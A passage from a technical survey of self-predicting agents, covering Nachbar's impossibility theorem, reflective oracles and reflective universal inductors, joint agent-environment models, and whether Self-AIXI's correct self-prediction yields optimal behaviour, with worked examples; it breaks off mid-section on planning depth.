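*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1997) showed that this failure is common. One of its examples is Matching Pennies with a class of three strategies: always heads, always tails, and a fair coin. Suppose a player who wants to match assigns positive probability to all three and sees the opponent open with heads. That rules out "always tails", so heads becomes the better choice. The best response has to adapt to the opponent's first move, and none of the three strategies does.

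Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved a more general version. Wyeth and colleagues summarize it as four conditions that no class can satisfy together:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from the class, each learns to predict the other's moves.
- Caution and symmetry: the class is closed under simple changes to a strategy, such as renaming its actions, and the same changes turn one player's strategies into strategies for the other.
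- Purity: there is a fixed ξ > 0 such that, for every stochastic strategy in the class, some deterministic strategy in the class takes only actions to which the stochastic one gives probability above ξ.
- Consistency: for any ε > 0, the class contains a strategy for each player that is within ε of the best response to that player's beliefs, after every history the player considers possible.

The theorem applies at any discount factor if the most a player can guarantee with a single fixed action is less than the player's best-response payoff against the opponent's most damaging mixture of actions. In Matching Pennies these amounts are 0 and 1/2. If the players are impatient enough, the theorem also applies whenever neither player has an action that is best whatever the other does. Defecting is such an action in the prisoner's dilemma, so the grim-trigger class does not contradict the theorem.

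For Matching Pennies, the proof goes as follows:

1. Take any deterministic strategy s in the class. Its "evil twin", in Nachbar's phrase, is the opposing strategy that makes s lose every round.
2. The evil twin is just s with some actions renamed, so by caution and symmetry it is also in the class.
3. By learnability, a player who uses s against the evil twin comes to expect a return near 0. Flipping a coin would guarantee 1/2, so s is not a best response to the player's beliefs.
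4. An optimal stochastic strategy randomizes only between optimal actions. Any deterministic strategy that takes only those actions is also optimal, and by purity the class contains one. This contradicts step 3.

The problem remains even if strategies only need to be approximately optimal. If a stochastic strategy is always within ε of the best response, Nachbar shows that the deterministic strategy that purity supplies is within ε/((1 − γ)ξ) of it. For ε = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.1, this bound is 0.1, far less than the loss of nearly 1/2 in step 3.

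### A stochastic policy with no deterministic counterpart

The oracle-computable class P_O satisfies three of the conditions. Its dominant mixture ζ ensures learnability, the class is closed under every computable change to a policy, and the oracle provides best responses by comparing action values. Purity must therefore fail, and Wyeth and colleagues give an explicit policy that violates it. Let T₁, T₂, … be a list of all machines with access to the oracle. At step t, the policy queries the oracle on whether T_t goes left with probability above 1/2 after the current history. It goes right if the answer is yes and left if the answer is no.

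The diagonal policy always halts, so it is in P_O. Now take any deterministic policy in P_O, and let T_n be a machine that computes it. At step n, T_n's action is certain, so the oracle's answer is also certain, and the diagonal policy takes the other action. The diagonal policy therefore gives probability zero to the action T_n takes. Since this holds for every deterministic policy in P_O, no ξ > 0 satisfies purity.

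The diagonal policy is on the list, say as T_m. It can belong to the class it diagonalizes against because at step m it goes left or right with equal probability, like the machine that contradicts its oracle.

Purity also fails for policies that players have a reason to use. Steps 1 to 3 of Nachbar's proof apply to P_O, so in repeated Matching Pennies no deterministic policy in P_O is a best response to ζ. But P_O does contain a best response to ζ, which must therefore be stochastic.

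Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then applies. Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who use ζ as their belief about each other and choose best responses from P_O eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of any computable repeated game. Very impatient players of Matching Pennies end up choosing heads about half the time, although none of them prefers to randomize.

Nachbar defends purity on grounds of complexity. A randomizing strategy contains a deterministic pattern and adds randomness to it, so anyone who considers the randomizing strategy should also consider the simpler deterministic one. This argument doesn't carry over to machines with a reflective oracle. Their randomness can come from the oracle's answers at exact ties. To remove that randomness, a machine would have to detect the ties, which it cannot do in general.

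A broader conclusion of Nachbar's still holds. Beliefs can be both learnable and consistent only if some kind of equilibrium assumption is built into them before play begins. A shared reflective oracle is a strong assumption of this kind, because it settles in advance how all the players' policies fit together.

Other classes avoid the theorem in different ways. The earlier fixed-point construction, which adds a single policy to a class, violates caution because it leaves out simple variants of that policy. *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) weakens learnability instead. It shows that convergence to equilibrium requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play, and that this weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of Nachbar's games, including coordination games.

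### Payoffs with random errors

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, assume nothing about the players' prior beliefs. They start with a two-player zero-sum game, such as Matching Pennies, in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their actions. They add a small random error to each payoff before the first round, drawing each error independently from a continuous distribution. Each player sees only their own payoffs. The players may have any discount factors below 1 and may use any rule for learning from observed actions, Bayesian or not.

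If the errors are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its forecasts goes to zero, so occasional bad forecasts are allowed. Play also fails to come close to a Nash equilibrium.

The argument is simplest for players who care only about the current round. If two such players predicted each other well and neither randomized, the loser would foresee the loss and switch moves, so at least one of them has to randomize.

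A perfectly rational player randomizes only when both actions have exactly the same expected payoff. The player's own payoffs determine the one forecast of the opponent's probability of playing heads at which this happens. That forecast is 1/2 without the errors, and with them it might be 0.5031 followed by infinitely many more digits.

The player's own payoffs contain no information about the opponent, so they cannot affect the forecast. The learning rule therefore fixes a forecast for every finite history before anyone knows the payoffs. There are only countably many finite histories, so there are only countably many forecasts, and a number drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of matching any of them.

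Patient players might follow predictable patterns for long-term gain, so Foster and Young need a longer proof for them. They show that good prediction would force both players to randomize for m rounds in a row, for any m. A player would then be indifferent between playing heads m times and playing tails m times. For large m, the difference in value between these two plans increases steadily with one combination of the player's payoffs, so it can be zero for at most one value of that combination, which again has probability zero.

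### How the oracle makes two values equal

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their players cannot have arbitrary real payoffs. Only countably many payoffs are computable, even with a given oracle, so a continuous random draw almost never produces one. The exact ties that Foster and Young rule out do occur with computable payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues say the oracle can make the two action values in Matching Pennies exactly equal, because its freedom in completing machines gives it enough influence over ζ.

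The oracle's answers at ties have a similar effect. Suppose player 1 cares only about the current round and gives weight 0.4 to player 2's actual policy. The other policies in the mixture together predict heads with probability 0.3. If player 2 is at an exact tie, the oracle may make player 2 choose heads with any probability r. Player 1's forecast is then

0.4 · r + 0.6 · 0.3,

which equals 1/2 if r is 0.8. Player 1 is now also at a tie, even though the forecast is still inaccurate. As the weight on player 2's actual policy approaches 1, the r that keeps player 1 at a tie approaches 1/2. Player 2's tie depends on player 1's policy in the same way, and the oracle has to satisfy both conditions at once.

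This reply is quite limited, because for any fixed oracle, Foster and Young's conclusion still holds for almost all real payoffs. Every set of payoffs is computable with some reflective oracle, so one could instead choose the oracle after drawing the payoffs. But the players' forecasts depend on the oracle, so the forecasts would then depend on payoffs that are supposed to be private, which Foster and Young rule out.

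The concession matters less if players accept slightly less than the best value. Suppose each player rounds their own payoffs to the nearest thousandth and plays an exact best response from P_O to the rounded payoffs. Rounding changes every value by at most 0.0005, so the players give up at most 0.001 by their own estimate. The rounded game is computable, so they learn to predict each other. Foster and Young's theorem does not cover these players because it assumes perfect rationality, where even the smallest difference in value decides the choice. The players must still share an oracle, since the rounded game also needs exact ties.

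A lone self-predicting agent often needs no ties. If going left always gives a reward of 1, going right always gives a reward of 0, and γ is below 1/2, a small random error in these rewards does not change the agent's choice. Exact ties are essential in the prize environment, which responds to the agent's self-model.

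## Can one model predict the agent and its environment together?

Self-AIXI models its environment and itself separately, learning about the environment only from percepts and about itself only from its actions. Meulemans and colleagues replace these two models with one. Their agent considers a countable class of universes. A universe λ gives the probability λ(a | h) of each action a after each history h, and the probability λ(e | h, a) of each percept e after that history and action. It therefore combines a policy with an environment, which may contain other agents.

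The agent's model is the mixture universe ρ, the weighted average of the universes in the class. The agent updates each universe's weight by Bayes' rule after every action and percept. The probabilities ρ(a | h) are the agent's self-model. The simplest version of the agent takes the action that would have the highest value if ρ generated everything that follows.

If the class contains every pair of a policy from P and an environment from M, and each pair's prior weight is the product of the policy's weight and the environment's weight, this agent is Self-AIXI with updated action values. Any other prior over these pairs links the agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the environment.

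### Actions as evidence about the environment

Suppose the agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same rewards as before. It considers two universes equally likely. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in one universe and 0.1 in the other. Within each universe, the two players choose independently.

| | One model of universes | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates | 0.82 | 0.5 |
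| Chance that the other player cooperates if the agent defects | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Expected reward for cooperating | 0.492 | 0.3 |
| Expected reward for defecting | 0.262 | 0.55 |

With one model, cooperating raises the weight of the cooperative universe from 1/2 to 0.9, so the chance that the other player cooperates is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. The agent therefore cooperates. With separate models, its action gives it no evidence about the other player, so it defects.

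The agent with one model follows evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what the agent would expect if it learned it had taken that action. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about, and here it gives the same numbers as the separate models. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential version partly because it allows this kind of cooperation. They also point out that current AI prediction models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. The evidential version helps only if the link between the players is real. Against a player who decides by coin flip, the cooperating agent earns 0.3 instead of the 0.55 it could have earned.

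### A class that contains the agent's universe

The question is now whether the class contains the universe that combines the agent's own policy with the true environment. If it does, ρ dominates this universe, and the forecasts of both actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities along the history that the agent produces. The circularity remains because the agent's policy, and therefore this universe, depends on the prior.

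Meulemans and colleagues state the task informally as Problem 5.1. They want a class of universes that contains

- every computable universe, and
- every universe in which one or more of their agents, each with a lower semicomputable prior over this same class, act in a computable environment.

They also want to add no more uncomputable universes than the second requirement makes necessary.

The obvious class to try is all programs that print actions and percepts, including programs that flip coins or stop printing at some point. These programs generate exactly the lower semicomputable universes, and with a suitable prior their mixture ρ is also in the class. But the agent's policy again requires conditional forecasts and maximization, which make it not lower semicomputable, so the universe that contains the agent is outside the class.

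In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes earlier work with Hutter showing that a joint model of the agent and its environment can fail to learn to predict percepts if the agent's actions form a sufficiently unfortunate sequence. It is unknown whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence.

### A predictor that answers questions about itself

Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem in two ways. One uses reflective oracles. The other is new and uses what they call a reflective universal inductor, a mixture over machines that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions.

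The machines print bits, and a code translates the bits into actions and percepts. With three percepts, for example, the codewords could be 0, 10 and 11. Every infinite string of bits then begins with exactly one codeword, so any output can be read as a history. Each machine can flip coins and consult the oracle, and its output probabilities define a universe. ρ is the sum of these universes, weighted by a lower semicomputable prior that gives every machine a positive weight.

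A query consists of a bit b, a string h of earlier bits and a threshold p. It asks whether ρ gives b a probability above p after h. The oracle must satisfy these conditions:

- If ρ(b | h) > p, it answers 1.
- If ρ(b | h) < p, it answers 0.
- If ρ(b | h) = p, it may answer at random, with a fixed probability for each query.

The definition is circular, because ρ depends on what the machines print, which depends on the oracle's answers about ρ.

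There is also a limit on queries. For each bit of output, a machine has to go through three phases:

1. It computes a number N without consulting the oracle.
2. It continues its computation, making at most N queries.
3. It prints the bit.

The query limit N can be arbitrarily large, but the machine must fix it before making its first query. For example, the machine could flip a coin until it first gets heads and, if that happens on flip i, set N = 4^i. If it always makes all N queries, the expected number of queries is infinite.

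The limit leaves room for binary search, because a machine can work out in advance how many queries it needs for a given precision.

### The existence proof and the query limit

Theorem 5.16 states that such an oracle exists for every lower semicomputable prior that gives all these machines positive weight. The proof again uses the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. It starts from a guess that assigns each query a probability that the answer is 1, and each possible next bit a forecast. It revises the answer probabilities by comparing the old forecasts with the thresholds, as in the proof for reflective oracles. The new forecasts are ρ's forecasts when the machines receive answers with the old probabilities.

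If a guess is one of its own permitted revisions, it gives an oracle and its inductor. The only step that needs a new argument is showing that the new forecasts depend continuously on the answer probabilities. Each forecast is a ratio ρ(hb)/ρ(h), and ρ(h) is never zero because some machine prints h. So it is enough to show that each machine's probability of printing a given string is continuous in the answer probabilities.

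Without the query limit, this can fail. Consider a machine that makes one query after another, all different, until it gets the answer 1, and then prints a bit. Suppose that the nth in a series of oracles answers 1 with probability 1/n to each of the first n queries and always answers 0 to the rest. The machine prints its bit with probability

1 − (1 − 1/n)^n,

which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. But the probability of the answer 1 to any single query approaches 0, so the oracles converge to one that always answers 0. With that oracle the machine never prints anything, and its probability of printing jumps from about 0.63 to 0.

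A machine that had to settle on 100 queries in advance would get the answer 1 with probability at most 100/n, which approaches 0 as it should. The proof extends this to all machines that obey the limit:

1. Before its first query, a machine's behaviour does not depend on the oracle. So for any small ε there is a number of steps d such that, whatever the oracle, the machine makes its first query after step d with probability at most ε.
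2. That leaves finitely many ways to reach a first query, each with its own N. Any run with at most N queries is at most 2^N times as likely under a given oracle as under one that answers by flipping a fair coin. Very long runs that are rare enough under the coin-flipping oracle are therefore rare under every oracle.
3. The remaining runs are finite in number and involve finitely many queries, so their total probability is continuous.

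The same argument then applies to each further bit.

Reflective oracles don't need this limit because they can assign any output probabilities to a machine that never halts. In the example, the limiting oracle could complete the silent machine with a probability of 0.63, so there would be no jump.

### Two oracles compared

| | Reflective universal inductor | Reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that fall silent | Their missing probability stays missing | The oracle divides it among the possible outputs |
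| Priors | One prior for all agents | A different prior for each agent if desired |
| Planning | Finitely many steps, with a small error | Exact, with no limit on the number of steps |
| Uniqueness | Fails for some priors, open in general | Fails |

Suppose a mixture contains two machines with weight 1/2 each, one that prints 1 and one that never prints anything. The inductor predicts 1 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 0. With a reflective oracle, the probability of 1 could be anything from 1/2 to 1. Meulemans and colleagues interpret the inductor's missing probability of 1/2 as the chance that the universe, including the agent, ceases to exist. This outcome adds nothing to the expected reward. They prefer this treatment because it is closer to Solomonoff's original method, but concede that the reflective oracle's arbitrary choices do not prevent accurate prediction when the true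 universe never stops producing output.

The inductor's oracle is built around one prior, so every agent that uses the oracle must share that prior. Changing the prior requires a new oracle and may change the class of universes. A reflective oracle answers questions about individual machines, so agents with different priors can each construct their own mixture from the same oracle.

This difference also affects planning. With a reflective oracle, an agent can compare two actions exactly by querying the oracle about a machine built to make that comparison. The inductor's oracle accepts queries only about ρ. An agent can use it to approximate action values, but calculating them exactly may take infinitely many queries, which is more than the limit allows.

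Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether a given prior has only one inductor. Some priors have more than one. Suppose one machine has prior weight 0.9 and all other machines share the remaining 0.1. This machine queries the oracle on whether ρ gives probability above 1/2 to the first bit being 1, then prints the oracle's answer. The probability ρ gives to a first bit of 1 is then at least 0.9 if the answer is 1 and at most 0.1 if the answer is 0, so either answer is correct. The fixed-point argument still works with either answer held fixed, so this prior has at least two inductors.

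### Which agents are in which class?

The two main theorems cover agents that plan different distances ahead. A k-step planner chooses the best actions for k steps and assumes that it will then act as its self-model predicts. With k = 1, it is the simple agent described at the start. An optimal planner plans as AIXI does.

By Theorem 5.29, a machine with access to a reflective oracle can carry out the policy of an optimal planner, or of a k-step planner for any k. If one or more of these agents act in an environment that such a machine can also generate, the resulting universe is in the class. The proof handles more than two actions by choosing the action's codeword one bit at a time. At each bit, one query compares the value of the best action whose code continues with 0 to that of the best action whose code continues with 1. Choosing among four actions with two-bit codes therefore takes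 two queries.

Theorem 5.31 gives a weaker result for the inductor. At step t, the agent plans k_t steps ahead and takes an action whose value is within ε_t of the best. The sequences k_t and ε_t must be computable, and ε_t must always be positive. A machine that obeys the query limit can then carry out the agent's policy. If the environment also comes from such a machine, the class contains the universe that combines the policy and the environment.

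To respect the limit, the agent ignores rewards beyond a certain horizon and finds the probability of each possible history up to that point by binary search. The number of queries depends only on k_t, ε_t, the discount factor and the numbers of actions and percepts, so the agent can compute a bound in advance. The bound may be enormous. For one-step planning with γ = 0.9 and ε_t = 0.01, the proof uses a horizon of 57 further steps, which gives more than 10^34 possible histories if there are two actions and two percepts.

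The theorem does not cover agents that plan exactly, even one step ahead. But it allows k_t to grow and ε_t to shrink over time, so the agent comes ever closer to optimal planning. Letting k_t grow matters because a planner with a fixed k can keep acting badly even when the class contains its universe.

### Wyeth's joint model

Wyeth independently proposed a joint model based on reflective oracles four months before the paper by Meulemans and colleagues. The agent, self-reflective AIXI, uses one mixture to predict both actions and percepts, and plans only one step ahead.

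Wyeth keeps the planning distance short because an agent may not control all its future actions. Samuel Alexander suggested the example of a robot cleaning up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms because it always assumes it will carry out its plan. Self-reflective AIXI can learn from its past actions that it tends to misbehave there and take this into account before going in. It still assumes that it controls its current action.

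Wyeth also asks how much difference it makes to have one model, the dominant mixture ρ over universes, rather than two, the dominant mixtures ζ over policies and ξ over environments. If all three mixtures use the same reflective oracle, the difference is a constant factor.

- Combining ζ with ξ gives a universe that a machine with the oracle can generate. It is therefore in the joint class, and ρ dominates it.
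- The action forecasts of ρ form a policy in the class that ζ dominates, and its percept forecasts form an environment in the class that ξ dominates. The combination of ζ and ξ therefore dominates ρ.

Wyeth's result is compatible with a theorem of Meulemans and colleagues about priors that favour short programs. If a policy and an environment share a long subroutine, a program for the whole universe needs to include it only once. They prove that the prior weight of such a universe can exceed the product of the separate weights for its policy and its environment by any factor. Their theorem compares the weights of individual universes, while Wyeth compares the probabilities that whole mixtures give to histories. The separate class of environments includes one whose percepts depend on the agent's actions exactly as ρ predicts, so a model that treats actions only as causes can learn the same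 correlations.

Wyeth calls the choice between one model and two "just an inductive bias", meaning it affects what the agent expects before it has much evidence. This can still change what the agent does. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma above, the two kinds of model lead to opposite choices, and a constant factor does not rule out such differences.

Wyeth's agent is very close to the reflective-oracle version that Meulemans and colleagues describe, although they also consider planning further ahead. In an online exchange after their paper appeared, Wyeth called the differences between the two approaches technical. Wyeth placed the new inductor halfway between Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle and logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A member of the Meulemans team replied that they had started from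 questions about multi-agent learning and had turned to AIXI and reflective oracles for formal tools.

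## Does an agent that predicts itself correctly act well?

An agent that predicts itself correctly does not necessarily act well. If the policy class P contains the agent's own policy, the agent learns to predict what it actually does. To choose well, it must also predict what it would do after actions it never takes, and its history may contain no evidence about that.

### What containment guarantees

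The total variation distance between two forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any future event. If π_S is in P, the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins implies that this distance between ζ and π_S goes to zero along the histories that π_S produces. Catt and colleagues point out that this holds in every environment, since dominance concerns only the probabilities of actions.

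Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the values of two policies differ by at most this distance. V^ζ_ξ therefore approaches V^{π_S}_ξ, which means the agent also learns the value of its own behaviour.

Both guarantees are on-policy, so they cover only histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. After any other history, the forecasts of ζ and π_S may stay far apart forever.

On-policy accuracy might be enough for an agent to act well, but only where its self-model can learn from the improvements that planning makes. At first, the agent improves on its self-model by one step of planning. Once the self-model has learned to predict the improved behaviour, another step of planning on top of it amounts to two steps, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues use this to explain intuitively why a one-step planner might end up acting like an agent that plans without limit.

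### The convergence proof

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI's value converges to AIXI's, with both values calculated under the mixture environment ξ. The first half of the proof shows that the agent soon has almost nothing to gain from changing a single action:

1. The best action is worth at least as much as the average action, so max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) ≥ V^ζ_ξ(h).
2. The agent takes the best action now and again at every later step, so V^{π_S}_ξ(h) ≥ max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a). The paper has an equals sign here, which is not right in general, but the inequality is all the proof needs.
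3. V^{π_S}_ξ(h) exceeds V^ζ_ξ(h) by at most the total variation distance, which goes to zero.

The difference between max_a Q^ζ_ξ and V^ζ_ξ therefore goes to zero too. Only step 3 of the proof needs π_S to be in P. The theorem's statement does not include this assumption, which comes from the lemma about merging.

The second half has to get from "no single change helps" to "no other policy is better". Let Δ(h) be the shortfall of the self-model, V*_ξ(h) − V^ζ_ξ(h), where V*_ξ is the best value any policy can achieve in ξ. Then

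Δ(h) ≤ [max_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) − V^ζ_ξ(h)] + γ · max_a (expected Δ after taking a).

The first term goes to zero. But the maximum in the second term covers every action, including those the agent never takes, and merging does not bound the shortfall after those. Catt and colleagues therefore assume that the policy is "sensible off-policy", which means that, from some time on, the expected shortfall after the worst action is at most 1 + α times the expected shortfall after the agent's own action, for some α with 1 + α < 1/γ.

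With this assumption the rest is short. Let β bound the first term from some time on, and let S be the largest expected shortfall from then on. Then S ≤ β + γ(1 + α)S, and so

S ≤ β / (1 − γ(1 + α)).

If γ is 0.9, α must be below 1/9. With α = 0.05, the bound is about 18β, which goes to zero as β does.

The expectations so far are over histories that ξ generates. In a true environment μ with prior weight w(μ), the expected shortfalls are at most 1/w(μ) times as large, so they also vanish. Catching up with AIXI's actual performance in μ requires the further assumption that ξ correctly forecasts what would happen if AIXI took over from Self-AIXI. This again requires correct forecasts about behaviour the agent may never show.

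Catt and colleagues also prove that if some sequence of policies becomes optimal in every environment of a class, Self-AIXI does too, provided that ζ is nearly as good as those policies after every history. They had not found interesting classes that meet this condition.

### An agent that never invests

In a small example of what can go wrong, the agent knows its environment, so any mistake must come from its self-model. Time is divided into rounds of two steps, and γ is 0.9. At the first step of a round, the agent can play safe for a reward of 0.6 or invest for no immediate reward. If it invested, it can collect 1 at the second step or skip and get 0. If it played safe, the second step offers no choice and no reward.

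At the start of the round, playing safe is worth 0.6 and investing and then collecting is worth 0.9, so the best policy is to invest and collect every time.

P contains two policies, each with prior weight 1/2:

- The cautious policy always plays safe. If it ever found itself with an investment, it would collect.
- The erratic policy invests in half of all rounds, and collects only 10% of the time when it has invested.

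Only the erratic policy invests, so when the agent considers investing and updates on that action, the cautious policy's weight drops to zero. Investing then looks worth 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09 in this round, and the later rounds look worse too, so the agent plays safe. If it did have an investment, it would collect, since 1 is more than 0. Its policy is therefore exactly the cautious one, which P contains.

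| Safe rounds so far | Weight of the cautious policy | Predicted chance of investing | Estimated worth of investing this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 32/33 | 0.015 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1024/1025 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |

After ten rounds, the total variation distance between ζ and π_S is 1/1025, and the total log loss never exceeds one bit. The self-model is excellent by any on-policy measure and improves every round. But its estimate for investing stays at a tenth of the true figure, and the agent always earns a third less than it could.

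The off-policy condition fails here. Once the cautious policy has nearly all the weight, the self-model's shortfall is about 0.14 after playing safe and 0.35 after investing. The second is about 2.5 times the first, but the condition allows at most 1.11 times.

The theorem depends on Δ being the shortfall of the self-model, ζ. Catt and colleagues word the condition as a property of π_S, and their lemma defines the shortfall by the value of the policy in question. If we use the true value of π_S, the shortfall is 0.14 after either action, because the agent really would collect, so the condition would hold and the theorem would be false. The proof uses the value of ζ, and Meulemans and colleagues write the condition that way.

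More confidence in the right policy doesn't help either. Even if the cautious policy starts with weight 0.999, an investment rules it out completely, and the estimate is still 0.09. Wyeth proposed a more transparent theorem in place of the off-policy condition, that an agent is nearly optimal if it gives enough weight to the hypothesis that it will keep acting as it does. Wyeth later marked the proof as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take, and doubted that the theorem was true as stated. The investment example confirms that the theorem does not hold for mixtures in general.

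### If the action does not count as evidence

The cautious policy loses its weight because the agent updates on the action it is considering. The other formula in the original paper omits this update. Wyeth and colleagues observe that this would make Self-AIXI a one-step causal decision theorist instead of an evidential one.

With that formula, the value of investing in this round is

(weight of cautious) · 0.9 + (weight of erratic) · 0.09.

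In the first round this is 0.495, so the agent plays safe. After one safe round, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3 and the value is 0.63, so the agent invests and then collects.

The agent has now invested, and the ordinary update after the action rules out the cautious policy. From then on the agent believes it is erratic, values investing at 0.09 and always plays safe. Its self-model keeps predicting an investment in half of all rounds, which incurs a log loss of one bit per round. P no longer contains the agent's policy, so this is not a case of correct self-prediction leading to good behaviour.

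The formula can fail even when P contains the agent's own policy. Suppose P also includes a timid policy, which always plays safe and would skip if it had invested. It has weight 1/2, and the other two policies have weight 1/4 each. While the agent plays safe, the timid and cautious policies predict the same actions, so the timid one stays twice as likely. The value of investing rises from about 0.25 towards 0.3, so it never reaches 0.6. The agent again follows the cautious policy, which P contains, and again never invests.

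The convergence proof also needs the update. Suppose an agent is rewarded for repeating its first action, and its two candidate policies, "always left" and "always right", are equally likely. Acting according to ζ is certain to earn the reward. Without the update, each first action seems to have only a 50% chance of earning it, so the best action looks worse than the average under ζ, and step 1 of the proof fails.

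### The conjecture about exotic classes

Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI is sensible off-policy except for some exotic classes of environments. A class of two policies might also look exotic, so a universal class with a Solomonoff prior, which favours short programs, is the interesting case.

Wyeth objected in July 2025 that the off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", and gave an informal counterexample that a forum member called Diffractor had suggested. An agent wants to get to another island. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. The best plan is to jump in and swim, but an agent that isn't sure it would swim may never jump, and so never find out. The condition amounts to assuming that the agent knows it would swim without ever having been in the water.

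Four months later, Meulemans and colleagues proved a result of this kind (Theorem 5.33). It applies both to Self-AIXI and to their own agents, which model agent and environment jointly, at every fixed planning depth k. For each k, there is a computable environment and a universal machine for which the agent never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even though the class contains the truth.

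For one-step planning, the environment works roughly like this, with γ = 0.9:

- Going up pays 0.85 at every step, as long as the agent has never gone down.
- The first time the agent goes down, it gets nothing. If it goes down again straight away it gets 1, and it keeps getting 1 while it keeps going down.
- Going up just after a first down pays nothing.

Switching to down for good is worth 0.9, more than the 0.85 for going up. But if the self-model predicts that the agent will go back up after one down, the agent expects no reward for two steps, and whatever follows is worth at most 0.81. So the agent always goes up. "Always up" is a simple program in the class, and the self-model learns to predict it perfectly. For larger k, the environment gives a reward of 1 only after k + 1 downs in a row, and the reward for going up is between γ^{k+1} and γ^k.

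The proof must still make the self-model predict a return to up after a run of downs that never occurs. It does this through the choice of universal machine, which determines the language and therefore the program lengths. In the chosen language, several copies of a program for "always up" and for the true environment have the shortest codes. Every program also has an altered version with a shorter code, which makes it possible to control the forecasts after histories the agent never produces.

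The investment example helps explain why the language matters so much. In a universal class, the erratic policy soon matters little, because each safe round halves its likelihood. After 1000 safe rounds it has lost 1000 bits. The class also contains a policy that plays safe for exactly 1000 rounds, then invests and collects. Specifying this policy requires little more than the number 1000, which takes a few dozen bits at most in an ordinary language. But the class also contains a similar policy that invests and then skips. The agent's estimate depends on which of the two has the shorter program in that language, and playing safe for longer doesn't change this.

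So the theorem refutes the conjecture for the standard universal class, though it uses an unusual machine to define the prior. The condition may still hold for natural machines, but nobody has shown this. Wyeth and colleagues say that the condition has not been established for any combination of policy and environment classes, and Meulemans and colleagues list finding such a combination as an open problem. The choice of machine usually matters little for Solomonoff priors, because it changes weights by at most a constant factor, which the data eventually outweigh. This argument fails for behaviour the agent never shows, because there are no data about it.

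Self-predicting agents can do well in practice. Catt and colleagues compared computable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments, and the Self-AIXI version did better in three and equally well in two. But the Self-AIXI agents used a practical predictor whose class wasn't guaranteed to contain their policies, so the experiments don't test the theorem's assumptions.

### Random exploration

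One repair is to make sure no action is ever completely off-policy. In the version of Self-AIXI that Kim and Lee study, the agent takes its best action with probability 1 − τ and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. With |A| actions, each then has probability at least τ/|A| after every history.

P still has to contain the agent's policy, now including the random exploration. Given this, Kim and Lee show that the agent's value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value in the true environment, with no off-policy condition. The proof goes as follows:

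1. By merging, the agent's forecasts become accurate on average over its own behaviour.
2. Any plan of n actions has some chance of coming up by accident. If the average error on-policy is at most 2β, the average error along the plan is at most 2β · (|A|/τ)^n. For a fixed n, this goes to zero with β.
3. So along any plan of fixed length, the agent's estimated action values become accurate, and a change to a single action gains almost nothing beyond what exploration costs. The proof bounds that cost by 2τ per step.
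4. The total shortfall is at most the gain available from one change now, plus γ times the expected shortfall one step later. Applying this L times gives a sum of discounted one-step gains, plus a remainder of at most γ^L.

Steps 2 and 4 replace the off-policy condition. The agent may still rate the worst action in the earlier proof poorly, but it now tries that action often enough to predict how it would act afterward.

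For large L, the losses from exploration add up to about 2τ/(1 − γ), which is the ε that remains. If γ is 0.9 and 1% of actions are random, the agent is guaranteed only to come within 0.2 of the best value. To guarantee 0.01, it can explore on only one step in 2000. Less exploration also slows learning. With two actions and τ = 0.1, the factor in step 2 is 20 per action, or about 10^13 for a plan of ten actions. The forecasts have to become more accurate by that factor before the bound is useful.

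In the investment example with τ = 0.1, an exploring version of the cautious policy invests by accident in 5% of rounds and then collects 95% of the time. Investing is now only ten times less likely under this policy than under the erratic one, so once the exploring policy has nearly all the weight, one investment barely reduces that weight. The agent then estimates that investing is worth about 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855, and it prefers investing to playing safe. So "cautious apart from exploration" can no longer be the agent's own policy, and a class that contains the agent's policy has to contain one that learns to invest.

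A well-known drawback of exploration is that the agent also tries things it can't undo. The exploring swimmer will eventually sink by accident. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which compares the agent's value with the best value available from its current situation, because a drowned agent has no better options. Catt and colleagues chose convergence to AIXI as their goal partly because earlier work had shown that agents with stronger guarantees of eventual optimality die with certainty.

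### Planning further ahead over time

The other repair does not change exploration. It uses a k-step planner, which relies on its self-model only after the first k steps. Meulemans and colleagues show, without needing an off-policy condition, that if k grows without limit, the agent's policy becomes as good as the best response to its own beliefs.

Planning a fixed number of steps k ahead isn't enough, even when k seems to cover everything relevant. In the investment example, a two-step planner can see that it would collect after investing, so the round is worth 0.9. But investing would also convince it that it is erratic, and an erratic policy earns only 0.345 on average in each later round instead of 0.6. Once the cautious behaviour has nearly all the weight, playing safe for ever is worth 0.316 over all future rounds.

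| Planning depth in steps | Estimated value of investing now | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.156 | Safe |
| 2 | 0.237 | Safe |
| 4 | 0.282 | Safe |
| 6 | 0.318 | Invest |

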